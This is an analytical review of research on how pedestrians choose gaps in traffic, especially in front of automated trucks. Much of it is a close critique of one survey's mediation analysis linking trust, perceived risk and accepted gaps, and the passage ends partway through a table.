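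The studies most likely conflict over speed because they hold different things constant. In a simulator, researchers fix the time gap, so a faster car starts further away and looms less. If they compare cars at the same distance, the faster one arrives sooner and looms more. *Research on Pedestrian Crossing Decision Models and Predictions Based on Machine Learning* relates crossing to the distance of the nearest vehicle and reports that higher speed made both elderly and middle-aged people less likely to cross.

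In *Pedestrian gap acceptance for mid-block street crossing*, Yannis, Papadimitriou and Theofilatos filmed people crossing mid-block in Athens and found that a vehicle's distance explained the accepted gap better than its speed. But most cars on a single street drive at similar speeds, so a car that is further away in metres is usually further away in seconds too, and street footage rarely separates the two.

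For research on trust, the size of speed's effect on accepted time gaps matters more than its direction. An automated car that keeps strictly to the limit may travel more slowly than the human-driven cars around it, and pedestrians may then want a longer gap in front of it for purely visual reasons. Comparisons of automated and human-driven vehicles therefore need to match their speeds.

### Vehicle size

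For the widths in the table, looming makes a truck look about 56% more urgent than a car at the same speed and distance. People also tend to judge that a large object will arrive sooner than a small one (the size-arrival effect), although this doesn't always change the gap they accept. In Athens, Yannis and colleagues found that vehicle size did affect the gaps people accepted. Looming depends on a vehicle's width but not its weight, so it doesn't account for the greater harm people expect from a truck.

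In *Pedestrian Profiling Based on Road Crossing Decisions* (2025), 281 adults surveyed in the UK and Australia read sixteen short descriptions of an approaching automated vehicle, each with a picture, and rated their willingness to cross on a scale scored from 1 to 20. The vehicle was a small car or a lorry, 80 m or 40 m away, travelling uphill or downhill, in sun or rain. At 48 km/h, these distances correspond to 6 s and 3 s. Distance had a large effect on willingness, and vehicle type had a medium one. Average willingness was highest (13.5) for a small car 80 m away, coming uphill on a sunny day, and lowest (6.0) for a lorry 40 m away, coming downhill in the rain.

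The survey cannot test the effect of looming, because respondents never saw a vehicle's image grow. The researchers had predicted from looming that people would cross more readily when the vehicle was coming uphill, and the answers matched that prediction. But respondents may have reasoned that a vehicle climbing a hill can stop in a shorter distance. If so, they were judging what the vehicle would do next, and trust could affect that judgement. Not everyone responded to size in the same way. A group of 27 people who were willing to cross in most scenarios slightly preferred the lorry.

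In Ye and colleagues' truck platoon study, participants accepted an average gap of 5.35 s in front of automated trucks, and part of that caution may come from the trucks' size.

### Age and waiting

Older people generally choose longer gaps, as Petzoldt found in the second experiment, where the older group was aged 65 to 80, but the size of the difference is uncertain. In *Developmental differences across the lifespan in the use of perceptual information*, older adults' odds of accepting a gap of any given size were 0.58 times those of younger adults, but the confidence interval ran from 0.27 to 1.18, so there may be no difference. Older adults' odds were 0.45 times those of children, a statistically significant result. Older adults also discriminated less between gaps, accepting more of the short ones and fewer of the long ones than younger adults did, so a group with a longer average gap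 may still accept some very dangerous ones.

Older people need extra time to cross. Webb, Bell and colleagues (2017), in *Crossing the road in time*, analysed 31,015 walking speed measurements from 10,249 people aged 60 and over in England. Only 10% of the measurements reached the 1.2 m/s that pedestrian signals assume. In the worked crossing, walking at 0.9 m/s instead of 1.2 m/s reduced the safety margin by 1 s. But if the acceptance curve is as steep as the invented one in the previous section, odds of 0.58 lengthen the critical gap by only about 0.4 s.

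The adjustment seems bigger in the machine-learning study. Almost all the elderly pedestrians in its model crossed once the nearest vehicle was more than 95 m away, compared with 75 m for middle-aged adults. A car at 50 km/h covers the extra 20 m in 1.4 s. But the distance at which nearly everyone crosses is a poor guide to behavior at short gaps, where the danger lies. Speed may add to that danger. According to Petzoldt's review of earlier work, Lobjois and Cavallo found that older people were especially likely to take shorter gaps in front of faster cars, while Oxley and colleagues found that people of all ages did so.

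The evidence on how waiting affects crossing remains mixed. Theofilatos and colleagues found that each earlier attempt to cross multiplied the odds of crossing by more than 16, which would raise a 9% chance to over 60%. Impatience may not explain all of this effect, because someone who has already stepped forward and back several times may have been eager to cross from the start. *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic* (2023) cites several studies in which people who tended to wait were also more cautious.

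Pedestrians may also compare gaps. Tian's thesis proposes that people facing a stream of traffic compare the looming of the car at the end of the current gap with that of the cars at the end of the gap they just refused and the next one. Someone who lets a 4 s gap pass because they can see a 6 s gap behind it is not necessarily afraid of the first. The model in *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic* builds on this idea. In one of its two datasets, it closely reproduced how crossings varied with speed and gap size (R² = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit).

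### Simulating a whole crossing

Developers of automated vehicles need simulated pedestrians that hesitate, change their minds and run, not just a curve of accepted gaps, to test driving software without endangering anyone. Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) built such a pedestrian model in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions repeatedly and learns from rewards and penalties.

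The simulated pedestrian receives noisy estimates of the distance, speed and acceleration of the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, up to 70 m away. It also receives the length of the crosswalk, its own position and speed, and the time since it began. Every 0.3 s, it chooses to stop, walk, run or step back, and its legs respond about a third of a second later. It earns 40 points for reaching the far side and loses 120 for a collision, 3 for coming within 3 m of a vehicle, and 12 for a full minute of delay. The researchers chose these values themselves, so the pedestrian's caution partly reflects their judgement.

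After training, the model reproduced ten patterns that earlier studies had found in people. It accepted more gaps when vehicles would take longer to arrive and, for the same arrival time, when they were moving faster. It also hesitated more and turned back more often in dense traffic. The model matches people mostly in the direction of these effects, because Wang and colleagues did not fit it to human data and its crossing times differ from people's. The evidence is weaker for one of the ten patterns, impatience. The researchers offered the same gap repeatedly and plotted the cumulative chance that the model had accepted it, which rose with time. A cumulative chance can never fall, so the curve would have risen even if the model had been equally likely to accept the gap each time.

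Vehicles hit the pedestrian in 7.5% of simulated crossings over 10,000 trials, compared with 23.3% for the simulator's default pedestrian. This is a large improvement, but the rate is still far higher than for real pedestrians.

Trust is not among the model's inputs. The researchers even turned off vehicles' yielding to pedestrians during training so that the model could not learn to rely on it. After further training in traffic that yielded more, the model hesitated less and crossed more smoothly. A person who had learned to trust drivers might change in the same way. But the new traffic was also slower and sparser, so the experiment can't show whether the model changed because it had learned to expect yielding or because the road was easier to cross.

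*Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset* (Al-Haideri and Farooq, 2026) uses recordings of 137 adults who crossed in front of a vehicle in Boston or Singapore, and divides the crossings into 1,875 one-second steps. Its model predicts whether a pedestrian will speed up or slow down at each step. The predictions are based on the relative speed of vehicle and pedestrian, the rate of looming, the distance left to walk, and a measure of collision risk that combines the vehicle's direction with the time until a collision. For some of these inputs, the model also uses values from a few seconds earlier.

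The model was right on 58% of 563 steps held out from training, compared with 52% for always guessing "slow down". The direction of the effects is still informative. Pedestrians tended to speed up when the vehicle's image was growing fast or when the threat lay ahead of them, and to slow down when it came from behind. The dataset contains only people who completed a crossing, so the model can't show which gaps they would have refused.

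A third model also leaves trust out. In *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model*, Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026) tested automated driving software against 100 simulated pedestrians, and dangerous encounters arose with only some of them. The simulated pedestrians differ in perception, thinking and movement, but the description of the model doesn't mention trust.

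Al-Haideri and Farooq attribute part of their model's errors to missing psychological information, such as attention and intent. Trust could be another missing factor, but sensors on a passing car can't record it. To add it to a model, researchers would have to question the people whose crossings they observe.

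## How strongly does trust affect the gap through perceived risk?

In Ye and colleagues' survey of 603 people, those who trusted automated trucks more saw less risk in crossing, and those who saw less risk accepted shorter gaps. The combined effect was small. Trust one standard deviation higher was associated with a gap about 0.1 s shorter, while the average accepted gap was 5.35 s. The reliability of that estimate depends on what the participants saw and answered, and on how the researchers combined the answers.

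### One video and one button press

The survey took about 15 minutes. Participants first answered questions about themselves, their everyday habits as pedestrians, and how well they understood and how much they trusted trucks and automated driving. They then watched a virtual scene from the kerb of a single-lane road on a sunny afternoon. A platoon of nine automated trucks, each 9.5 m long, 2.8 m wide and 4.1 m tall, came from the right at a constant 20 km/h, with headways that grew from 2 s to 9 s. The road had no zebra crossing, because trucks in China have to yield to pedestrians waiting at one.

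Participants had to let the first truck arrive, then press a button at "the last moment" they felt safe to cross. Each person pressed once, nobody walked, and the trucks did not react. Ye and colleagues describe both a headset with a handheld remote and an online platform that accepted one entry per internet address, so it is unclear how many participants used the headset.

Participants rated the risk only after pressing. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated how much they agreed that crossing in the situation shown was very dangerous, that an accident would have very serious consequences, that an approaching automated truck made them more vigilant, and that the truck might lose control. These statements concern the whole video, not the gap each person chose, so someone who took a 3 s gap and someone who took a 9 s gap rated the same scene.

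Two of the trust scale's six statements describe paying less attention: feeling more comfortable using a phone or talking while crossing in front of an automated truck, and spending less effort watching the surroundings. A high score therefore partly reflects a willingness to be careless near these trucks.

The table shows how many people accepted each headway. The last two columns are calculated from the trucks' length and speed, assuming headways are measured from front bumper to front bumper.

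| Headway taken | People | Share | Time since the first truck arrived | Clear gap between trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 5 | 0.8% | 0 s | 0.3 s |
| 3 s | 56 | 9.3% | 2 s | 1.3 s |
| 4 s | 86 | 14.3% | 5 s | 2.3 s |
| 5 s | 211 | 35.0% | 9 s | 3.3 s |
| 6 s | 140 | 23.2% | 14 s | 4.3 s |
| 7 s | 44 | 7.3% | 20 s | 5.3 s |
| 8 s | 50 | 8.3% | 27 s | 6.3 s |
| 9 s | 11 | 1.8% | 35 s | 7.3 s |

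The mean accepted headway was 5.35 s, with a standard deviation of 1.43 s, and 10% of participants took 3 s or less. If everyone who took a short headway would also have taken a longer one, the share of willing participants passes one half at about 4.7 s, which is the critical gap on the study's scale. Ye and colleagues also report that participants watched about five gaps on average, but the mean headway corresponds to 4.35 gaps, including the one taken. The headways rose from 2 s in steps of 1 s, so a participant who took the 5 s headway had seen four.

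### How structural equation modelling works

Trust and perceived risk can't be measured directly, so Ye and colleagues used structural equation modelling, which simultaneously estimates attitudes from questionnaire answers and the relationships between those attitudes.

The measurement part treats each answer as a mixture of an underlying attitude and everything else that affects how a person answers:

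answer = loading × attitude + noise

If people's answers to six statements about trust rise and fall together, the program treats what they share as one attitude and the rest as noise. If a statement has a loading of 0.8, the attitude accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in its answers. In this study, trust accounted for an average of 63% of the variation in the answers to its six statements, and perceived risk for 52% of the variation in the answers to its four. Nearly half the variation in the risk answers therefore came from something other than the attitude those statements share.

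The structural part is a set of regressions. The researchers decide in advance which attitude affects which, and the program estimates a coefficient for each link. Without the habits, which come in below, the links for the proposed chain are

perceived risk = a × trust + other influences

gap = b × perceived risk + c × trust + other influences

The coefficients are standardised, so a is the change in perceived risk, in standard deviations, that goes with one standard deviation more trust. The number b does the same for perceived risk and the gap, among people with equal trust, and c for trust and the gap, among people who see equal risk. Putting the first equation into the second gives

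gap = (a × b + c) × trust + other influences

The product a × b is the indirect effect, the part of the relationship that runs through perceived risk. The direct effect is c.

The program searches for the loadings and coefficients that best reproduce the correlations in the data, and fit statistics measure how closely they do so. In this study, four of the five fit statistics met the usual thresholds, and the fifth fell just short (0.88, where 0.90 is customary). A good fit means that the assumed links are compatible with the data, but it doesn't establish their direction, since a model in which perceived risk shapes trust might fit equally well.

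Researchers often use bootstrapping to check whether an indirect effect could be due to chance. They draw 603 people at random from the sample of 603, so that some are drawn more than once and others not at all, and estimate the model again. After many repetitions, the spread of the estimates shows how much the result depends on who happened to take part.

### From trust to the gap

Ye and colleagues estimated the effect of trust on perceived risk (a) at −0.17 and the effect of perceived risk on the gap (b) at 0.49. The indirect effect of trust on the gap is the product of the two, −0.08. All three effects were statistically significant. The direct effect was −0.02 and not significant, so the data did not support their hypothesis that trust shortens the gap among people who perceive the same risk.

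The study reports full mediation, meaning that trust affects the gap only through perceived risk. The result doesn't establish this, because the study gives no confidence interval for the direct effect, and with a sample of 603 it could well have missed a direct effect as large as the indirect one.

A standardised coefficient turns into seconds when multiplied by the standard deviation of the accepted gap, 1.43 s:

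- one standard deviation more perceived risk: 0.49 × 1.43 ≈ 0.70 s longer
- one standard deviation more trust, through perceived risk: 0.08 × 1.43 ≈ 0.11 s shorter

A person one standard deviation above the average trusts the trucks more than about 84% of the sample. Headways came in whole seconds, so a difference of 0.11 s is an average, equivalent to 11 people in every 100 choosing a headway one second shorter. In the worked crossing, greater trust cut the gap from 4 s to 3.5 s. At 0.11 s per standard deviation, that would take a difference in trust of more than four standard deviations, roughly the distance between the least trusting 1% and the most trusting 1%.

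The estimate is also imprecise. The link from trust to perceived risk was significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, so its standard error is between 0.07 and 0.09. The true coefficient could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to about −0.3. Even at −0.3, a one-standard-deviation increase in trust would shorten the gap by only 0.2 s.

The effect shrinks further for anyone who compares trusting and distrustful people without allowing for their habits. According to Ye and colleagues' correlations, participants who trusted automated trucks more saw slightly less risk (−0.12), but they also reported slightly more considerate behaviour (0.16) and slightly fewer traffic violations (−0.10). People with those two habits tended to take longer gaps. Adding up the routes by which trust and the gap are related gives their plain correlation:

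−0.02 + (0.49 × −0.12) + (0.30 × 0.16) + (−0.16 × −0.10) ≈ −0.01

The 0.30 and −0.16 are the direct coefficients for considerate behaviour and for violations. The sum is approximate because it omits some small paths, but these barely change it. Within this sample, knowing how much a person trusted automated trucks would barely have helped predict the gap they took. The effect of −0.08 appears only when comparing people with similar habits.

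### Habits matter more than trust

The Pedestrian Behavior Questionnaire supplied the habits, and several had larger effects than trust did. The table converts the coefficients to seconds.

| One standard deviation more of | Route to the gap | Coefficient | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | direct | 0.49 | 0.70 s longer |
| Positive behaviours | direct | 0.30 | 0.43 s longer |
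| Positive behaviours | through perceived risk | 0.12 | 0.17 s longer |
| Errors | through perceived risk | −0.17 | 0.24 s shorter |
| Violations | direct | −0.16 | 0.23 s shorter |
| Trust in automated trucks | through perceived risk | −0.08 | 0.11 s shorter |
| Aggressive behaviours | through perceived risk | −0.06 | 0.09 s shorter |

Ye and colleagues write that people who followed the rules and behaved considerately accepted a gap "larger by approximately 30%". They misread the coefficient of 0.30, which means 0.30 of a standard deviation (1.43 s). The direct difference is therefore 0.43 s, or 8% of the average gap, whereas a 30% increase would be 1.6 s. Including the effect through perceived risk brings the total for positive behaviours to 0.60 s, or 11%.

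Part of that effect may come from the questionnaire's wording. One of the four statements about positive behaviour describes letting a car go by, even when the pedestrian has the right of way, if no other vehicle is behind it. People who habitually wait for cars will probably also wait for a longer gap between trucks, so the questionnaire and the button press partly measure the same behaviour.

According to the abstract of Ye and colleagues' published article, perceived risk "fully mediated" the effects of both trust and habits. In the results, however, perceived risk mediated only part of the effect of positive behaviours, and violations shortened the gap directly. People who often break traffic rules apparently accepted shorter gaps without thinking the crossing any safer, which fits the earlier distinction between perceiving a risk and being willing to take it.

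### Where the trust comes from

Ye and colleagues also modelled what influences trust in automated trucks. People who said they understood automated driving trusted the technology more (0.71), and those who trusted the technology trusted automated trucks more (0.38). Understanding also had a direct link to trust in automated trucks (0.37). Its total effect is 0.37 + 0.71 × 0.38, or 0.64, by far the strongest influence on trust that they modelled. Understanding of ordinary trucks had a total effect of 0.35.

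Understanding of automated driving is only weakly linked to the gap through trust. One standard deviation more understanding goes with 0.64 of a standard deviation more trust, which in turn goes with a gap about 0.07 s shorter. Participants rated their own understanding, using statements such as that they knew how automated vehicles operate, and nobody tested their knowledge. These ratings correlated at 0.77 with trust in automated trucks, so the two are hard to tell apart, and some people may have agreed with everything because they felt positive about automated vehicles.

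The scale for trust in ordinary trucks consists of three statements that express distrust: trucks pose a significant risk to pedestrians on urban roads, their size may limit the driver's view, and they are harder to avoid than cars. Ye and colleagues don't mention reversing the scores. If they didn't, the positive coefficient of 0.48 between understanding trucks and "trusting" them means that people who know more about trucks consider them more dangerous. The coefficient of 0.14 between this scale and trust in automated trucks would then mean that people who worry more about ordinary trucks trust automated ones slightly more. That is plausible, since sensors might detect what a driver in a high cab can't see, but it would be the opposite of the researchers' conclusion that trust in ordinary trucks carries over to automated ones.

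Participants with professional experience in transport, who made up 40% of the sample, don't fit the chain well. They said they understood both trucks and automated driving better than the others did, which under the model should go with more trust and less perceived risk. But they rated the crossing as riskier, and professional experience was the only demographic characteristic that made a significant difference to perceived risk. Perhaps they knew more about how badly a truck can injure a pedestrian, in which case knowledge can raise both trust in the vehicle and the estimate of harm.

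### The neural network

Structural equation modelling assumes straight-line relationships, but trust might, for example, matter only above a certain level. Ye and colleagues therefore also trained artificial neural networks, which can fit curves. They trained on nine tenths of the participants and tested on the remaining tenth, repeating this ten times. To rank the inputs, they shuffled each input's values at random among the participants and measured how much worse the predictions became. The input whose shuffling worsened the predictions most scores 100%, and the others are scored relative to it.

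| What the network predicted | Ranking of the inputs |
|---|---|
| Accepted gap | perceived risk 100%, positive behaviours 51%, violations 44% |
| Perceived risk | errors 100%, positive behaviours 64%, trust in automated trucks 59%, aggressive behaviours 52% |
| Trust in automated trucks | understanding of automated driving 100%, trust in automated driving 71%, understanding of trucks 65%, trust in ordinary trucks 37%, driving licence 9% |

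The rankings match those from the structural equation model, except that understanding of automated driving and trust in automated driving swap places as the leading influence on trust in automated trucks. Trust's 59% means that shuffling the values for trust worsened predictions 59% as much as shuffling the values for errors. It doesn't measure how many seconds trust changes the accepted gap by.

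The networks also could not have detected a direct but nonlinear effect of trust on the gap. The researchers gave each network only the inputs that the structural equation model had found significant, so the network that predicted the gap never received trust.

The accuracy of the networks is hard to interpret too. The typical error for the accepted gap was about 0.011, with no unit. The networks' outputs lie between 0 and 1, so if 0 stands for 2 s and 1 for 9 s, the error is less than a tenth of a second. Three questionnaire scores could not credibly predict choices in whole seconds that closely. The networks may have been predicting scores that the structural equation model had produced, in which case the close agreement between the two methods is not independent confirmation.

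### What the rising headways hide

Because the gaps were presented in increasing order here, as in Janouch and colleagues' simulator, pedestrians who accepted larger gaps had also waited longer. Someone who took the 5 s headway had waited 9 s since the first truck arrived, and someone who took the 9 s headway had waited 35 s.

The instruction to press at the last moment that feels safe adds to the difficulty. It makes sense when a single vehicle approaches, because crossing gets steadily more dangerous. But when the gaps widen, crossing gets safer, and the last safe moment falls somewhere in the final, longest gap. Most participants evidently took the instruction to mean the first gap they would accept, but some of the 61 people who pressed at 8 s or 9 s may have been following it literally.

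In an experiment at the University of Puerto Rico at Mayagüez, 48 people wearing headsets walked across a virtual street. Figueroa-Medina and Valdés-Díaz (2022) found that the more gaps participants had watched, the shorter the one they accepted, but this may reflect the traffic schedule rather than impatience. In some runs every gap was 3 s long. People let many of those gaps pass, and when they finally crossed, the gap they accepted had to be 3 s. The regression did not separate these runs from the ones in which every gap was 5 s.

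The same experiment shows how unreliable one choice can be. *Study of Gap Acceptance and Walking Speeds of Pedestrians*, the full report by Figueroa-Medina, Valdés-Díaz and colleagues (2020), describes a 72-year-old man who watched 390 gaps before crossing in one run and 395 in another, then 9 and 5 in his next two. The researchers suspected that he was getting used to the equipment, and left out the two long runs. Ye and colleagues gave each participant only one attempt, so they couldn't tell whether that choice was typical. This random variation doesn't bias the estimate of 0.11 s in either direction, but it does make it less certain.

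The 2026 study also didn't show anyone trucks with human drivers, so it can show whether people who trust automated trucks more behave differently, but not whether automation itself made anyone more cautious. A conference poster by Ye, Che and Liang (2024), *Exploring the Influence of Pedestrian Attitude, Propensity, and Risk Perception*, concluded that people see automated trucks as risky and become more careful as a result. The 2026 study can't confirm this, because the same people might have been just as careful in front of ordinary trucks.

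Trust may also have had little effect because the trucks drove at a fixed speed and never gave any sign that they might brake. The spacing was also unusual, with the last two trucks in the video at least 40 m apart, whereas Ye and colleagues cite research in which trucks about 10 m apart saved 10–15% of their fuel. In a real platoon, most pedestrians would probably face a row of short, equal gaps and then open road.

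The sample was 75% male and 79% under 35, and 94% of participants held a driving licence. Ye and colleagues acknowledge the skew towards young people. The skew probably affects the coefficients more than the average gap, which did not differ significantly by age or sex in this sample. Trust, risk and the gap might be related quite differently in older people who walk slowly, but this can't be tested with only 126 participants aged 35 or over, all in one category.

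### Headway or gap?

Ye and colleagues use the same numbers for the headways between trucks and the time gaps participants chose. If the numbers are headways, the clear gaps are shorter by the 1.7 s each truck takes to pass, and the average accepted gap is about 3.6 s instead of 5.35 s.

The difference would not affect the conversion of the coefficients, because subtracting the same 1.7 s from everyone leaves the standard deviation unchanged. But it does change what the choices mean. The pedestrian in the worked crossing needed 2.9 s, which fits into a clear gap of 4 s. With a 4 s headway, the next truck would arrive after 2.3 s. A quarter of the participants chose 4 s or less, so whether their choices were tight but feasible or impossible depends on the definition.

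In the closest earlier study, *Gap acceptance study of pedestrians crossing between platooning autonomous vehicles* (2019), Woodman, Lu and colleagues used headsets to show 28 people a platoon of four automated "pods", small passenger vehicles about as tall as a van. They kept the gaps within each platoon equal and measured each gap as the time from one pod finishing its pass to the next one starting. Nobody accepted a 2 s gap. On a road with a pavement, with the pods travelling at 16 km/h, participants accepted 53 of the 84 gaps of 3 to 5 s (63%).

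The comparison between trucks and pods depends on whether the truck study's figures are clear gaps or headways. If they are clear gaps, the corresponding share is only 31%, and people were far more cautious with trucks than with pods. If they are headways, the share is about 71%, and people were slightly bolder with trucks. Neither result would be conclusive, because the tasks differed in other ways.

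### Were people more cautious because they faced trucks?

Ye and colleagues compare their average gap of 5.35 s with the average from the Puerto Rico experiment and attribute their longer gap to the size, weight and limited manoeuvrability of trucks. They give the Puerto Rico average as 4.00 s in their discussion and as 4.5 s in an appendix. Figueroa-Medina and Valdés-Díaz report 4.00 s for a one-lane street, 5.60 s for a two-lane street and 4.48 s overall. *Analysis of walking speeds and success rates on mid-block crossings* (Figueroa-Medina, Valdés-Díaz and colleagues, 2023) rounds the overall figure to 4.5 s. Since Ye and colleagues showed a one-lane road, 4.00 s is the right figure to compare with theirs.

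Even so, it doesn't support their conclusion. On the one-lane street, a third of the Puerto Rico runs had only 3 s gaps and another third only 5 s gaps, so participants in those runs couldn't choose a gap size. In the remaining third, gaps varied at random from 2 s to 5 s, so the average accepted gap couldn't exceed 5 s. Figueroa-Medina and colleagues report averages of 4.4 s to 4.8 s for those runs, depending on the participants' sex and the speed of the traffic. In the truck study, 245 people (41%) took a headway longer than any offered in Puerto Rico. Some of the difference between the two averages must come from the longer headways available in the truck study.

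The Puerto Rico gaps were headways too, because Figueroa-Medina and colleagues equate a 3 s gap with 1,200 vehicles an hour, which is true only if the 3 s includes the time a vehicle takes to pass. A 4.5 m car at their two speeds, 24 and 40 km/h, passes in 0.4 s to 0.7 s. Subtracting this leaves clear gaps of 3.3 s to 3.6 s. If the truck headways were also measured front to front, the clear gap in the truck study was 3.6 s, and the 1.35 s difference between the studies shrinks to 0.3 s at most.

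The Puerto Rico researchers don't describe their traffic as automated. Ye and colleagues call it a platoon of automated vehicles in their discussion but list the experiment among studies of human-driven vehicles in their appendix. The Puerto Rico participants also physically crossed the virtual street, up to twelve times each, while the truck study's participants pressed a button once. Because the two experiments vary in so many ways, the difference between their averages can't isolate an effect of trucks or of automation.

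## Does trust lower perceived risk, or do the two merely go together?

Ye and colleagues interpret the coefficient of −0.17 between trust and perceived risk to mean that trusting automated trucks makes people see less danger in crossing. But people who like automated vehicles in general may both trust them and play down the danger, without one attitude affecting the other. People may also judge a crossing by what they did, so that someone who has just chosen a short gap concludes that it can't have been very dangerous. A campaign that raised trust alone would shorten accepted gaps only if trust itself has an effect.

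### Trust, liking and hindsight

The idea that trust lowers perceived risk comes from research on hazards that ordinary people can't assess themselves. Someone who can't inspect a nuclear power station has to rely on the people who run and regulate it. *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception* reports a survey of students at the University of Zürich. In its model, people trust those who share their values, and that trust makes a technology seem more beneficial and less risky. The model explained the students' views of pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener very well.

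Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, asked 1,070 people about 33 hazards, from bicycles to asteroid impacts. People considered a hazard less risky when they had more trust in the authorities responsible for it, with a standardised coefficient of −0.16. The coefficient is almost the same as in the truck survey, but Pauer and colleagues compared each person's ratings of different hazards, while Ye and colleagues compared different people's ratings of one scene. Trust in a regulator also differs from trust in a truck's sensors.

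If trust stands in for knowledge, it should matter most to people who feel they know little, which would include most pedestrians who have never met an automated vehicle. Siegrist and Cvetkovich found this pattern among 90 students in 2000. Pauer and colleagues repeated the study and found the opposite, with a coefficient of −0.15 among people who felt they knew little and −0.18 among those who felt they knew a lot. In an exploratory analysis, trust mattered slightly more to people who felt they had too little control over a hazard (−0.13 against −0.10). Pedestrians usually have some control because they can stay on the kerb, so they may rely on trust less than people who live near a chemical plant.

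The explanation based on liking draws on the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut of judging something's risks and benefits by how one feels about it overall. People tend to rate whatever they consider risky as less useful, even though many useful things are dangerous. Finucane et al. (2000), in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, found that this tendency grew stronger when people had to answer quickly, with less time for analysis. A second experiment tested whether ratings of risk and benefit would move together when people received information designed to make a hazard seem better or worse.

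*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated that second experiment with 1,552 people. Participants rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about only the risks or only the benefits of each, and then rated them again. Information about risks changed the perceived benefits, and information about high benefits lowered the perceived risks, but information about low benefits did not raise the perceived risks. The researchers warn that the experiment doesn't show that feelings cause these changes, since people might reach the same ratings by reasoning. If the affect heuristic applies to pedestrians, hearing that truck platoons save fuel should make crossing in front of one seem less dangerous, even though saving fuel doesn't affect whether the truck will brake.

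Trust may itself express such a feeling. In *Trust in Risk Regulation*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005) compared two models using three sets of data on the British public's views of genetically modified food. In the first, trust determines how acceptable people find the food, and in the second, trust reflects how acceptable they already find it. The results favoured the second model, and feelings accounted for much of what trust, perceived risk and perceived benefit had in common.

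Ye and colleagues cite Siegrist's 2021 review, *Trust and Risk Perception*, for the idea that trust works indirectly. But Siegrist concludes there that most studies use surveys, which reveal little about causes, and calls for experiments to test whether trust shapes people's attitudes to a technology or results from them.

The hindsight explanation resembles self-perception in psychology, in which people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour. In their review, Ye and colleagues mention a virtual reality experiment by Bindschädel and colleagues (2021), in which the way 51 participants crossed predicted how safe they said they had felt. This might show that people judge their safety by what they did, but feeling safer may also have changed how they crossed.

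### What a mediation analysis can show

In a mediation analysis, the researcher chooses the order of the variables, and the calculation can't check that choice. For an order X → M → Y, where r is the correlation between two variables,

effect of X on M = r(XM)

effect of M on Y = (r(MY) − r(XM) × r(XY)) ÷ (1 − r(XM)²)

and the indirect effect is the product of the two. Suppose a survey measures only trust, perceived risk and the gap. It finds a correlation of −0.17 between trust and risk, 0.49 between risk and the gap, and −0.08 between trust and the gap, figures chosen to resemble the truck survey's coefficients. The table shows the results for three orders.

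| Assumed order | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trust → perceived risk → gap | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| Gap → perceived risk → trust | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| Trust → gap → perceived risk | −0.04 | −0.13 |

The proposed chain and its reverse both show full mediation, with identical numbers. All three orders reproduce the correlations exactly, so no measure of fit can distinguish them. The same three correlations could also arise if trust had no effect, for example if a general liking for automated vehicles correlated at 0.60 with trust and −0.28 with perceived risk, and only perceived risk affected the gap. Bootstrapping doesn't help either, because the reverse chain would pass that test too. The truck survey's model contains many more variables, so some orders might fit worse than others, but Ye and colleagues report only their own order.

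This problem also arises in real data. *The mediating effects of perceived stress and exercise addiction risk*, a study of emotional eating among students, found a significant indirect effect whichever of its two intermediate variables came first in the model. Measuring the variables in the right order helps but doesn't solve the problem. *Trait mindfulness and competitive-race flow in swimmers* measured mindfulness first, then control of attention, then absorption in the race. The indirect effect was 0.127 in that order and 0.138 when the last two variables were swapped in the model.

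A mediation analysis also assumes that no hidden factor affects both the intermediate variable and the outcome. Someone who wants to look responsible may wait for a long gap and also agree that crossing is dangerous, even if the sense of danger didn't influence the choice. Randomly assigning people to higher or lower trust would not remove this problem, because their perceived risk would still not be randomly assigned. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* points out that researchers can't test some of these assumptions with data. According to *Uncovering psychological mechanisms mediating the effects of drugs*, the estimates may be badly biased in a direction nobody can determine when all the measurements come from one occasion.

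The mediation analysis can still provide evidence against a proposed causal chain. If trust and perceived risk had been unrelated in the truck survey, Ye and colleagues would have found no indirect effect.

### The truck survey's order and wording

*Practical challenges in mediation analysis* states the basic rule that the cause must precede the intermediate variable, which must precede the outcome. In the truck survey, participants answered the trust questions, watched the video, pressed the button and only then rated the risk. The survey therefore measured perceived risk, the supposed cause of the choice, after the choice.

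The best defence of Ye and colleagues' order is that people can sense danger before they report it. Participants presumably formed an impression of the trucks while watching, acted on it and then described it. The researchers couldn't have asked how dangerous the scene was before anyone had seen it, and asking halfway through the video might have made people more careful. Trust came before the trucks appeared, and a settled opinion about automated trucks is more likely to influence how someone sees one scene than one scene is to change that opinion.

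The survey's numbers also support this defence. Pressing the button could have linked trust to the risk ratings only if trusting people had chosen different gaps, and the difference was small. Among people with similar habits, one standard deviation more trust went with a gap only about 0.1 of a standard deviation shorter. Even if the choice of gap affected the risk ratings with a coefficient of 0.49, this would account for only about −0.05 of the −0.17 link between trust and perceived risk, so hindsight can't explain most of that link. It could still explain part of the stronger link between perceived risk and the gap. The estimated effect of trust on the gap through perceived risk, which is the product of the two links, would then be too large.

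Another problem is that the trust and risk statements overlap in meaning. Feeling "safer" crossing in front of an automated truck is close to the opposite of finding the crossing dangerous, and watching the surroundings less is close to the opposite of becoming more vigilant. The risk statement that the truck might lose control practically expresses distrust. Anyone who answered consistently would score high on one scale and low on the other, whether or not trust affects perceived risk.

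Given this overlap, the two scales correlate surprisingly weakly, at −0.12, so they share only about 1.4% of their variation. Ye and colleagues tested whether the scales were distinct, and they easily met the usual statistical standard. The weak correlation may be partly due to the word "safer", which invites a comparison. A participant could feel safer in front of an automated truck than an ordinary one and still think it very dangerous to cross in front of either. The overlap has therefore probably not inflated the correlation by much, but it makes the trust score harder to interpret.

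Perceived risk had a much stronger relationship with what participants said about their everyday habits:

| Scale | Correlation with perceived risk |
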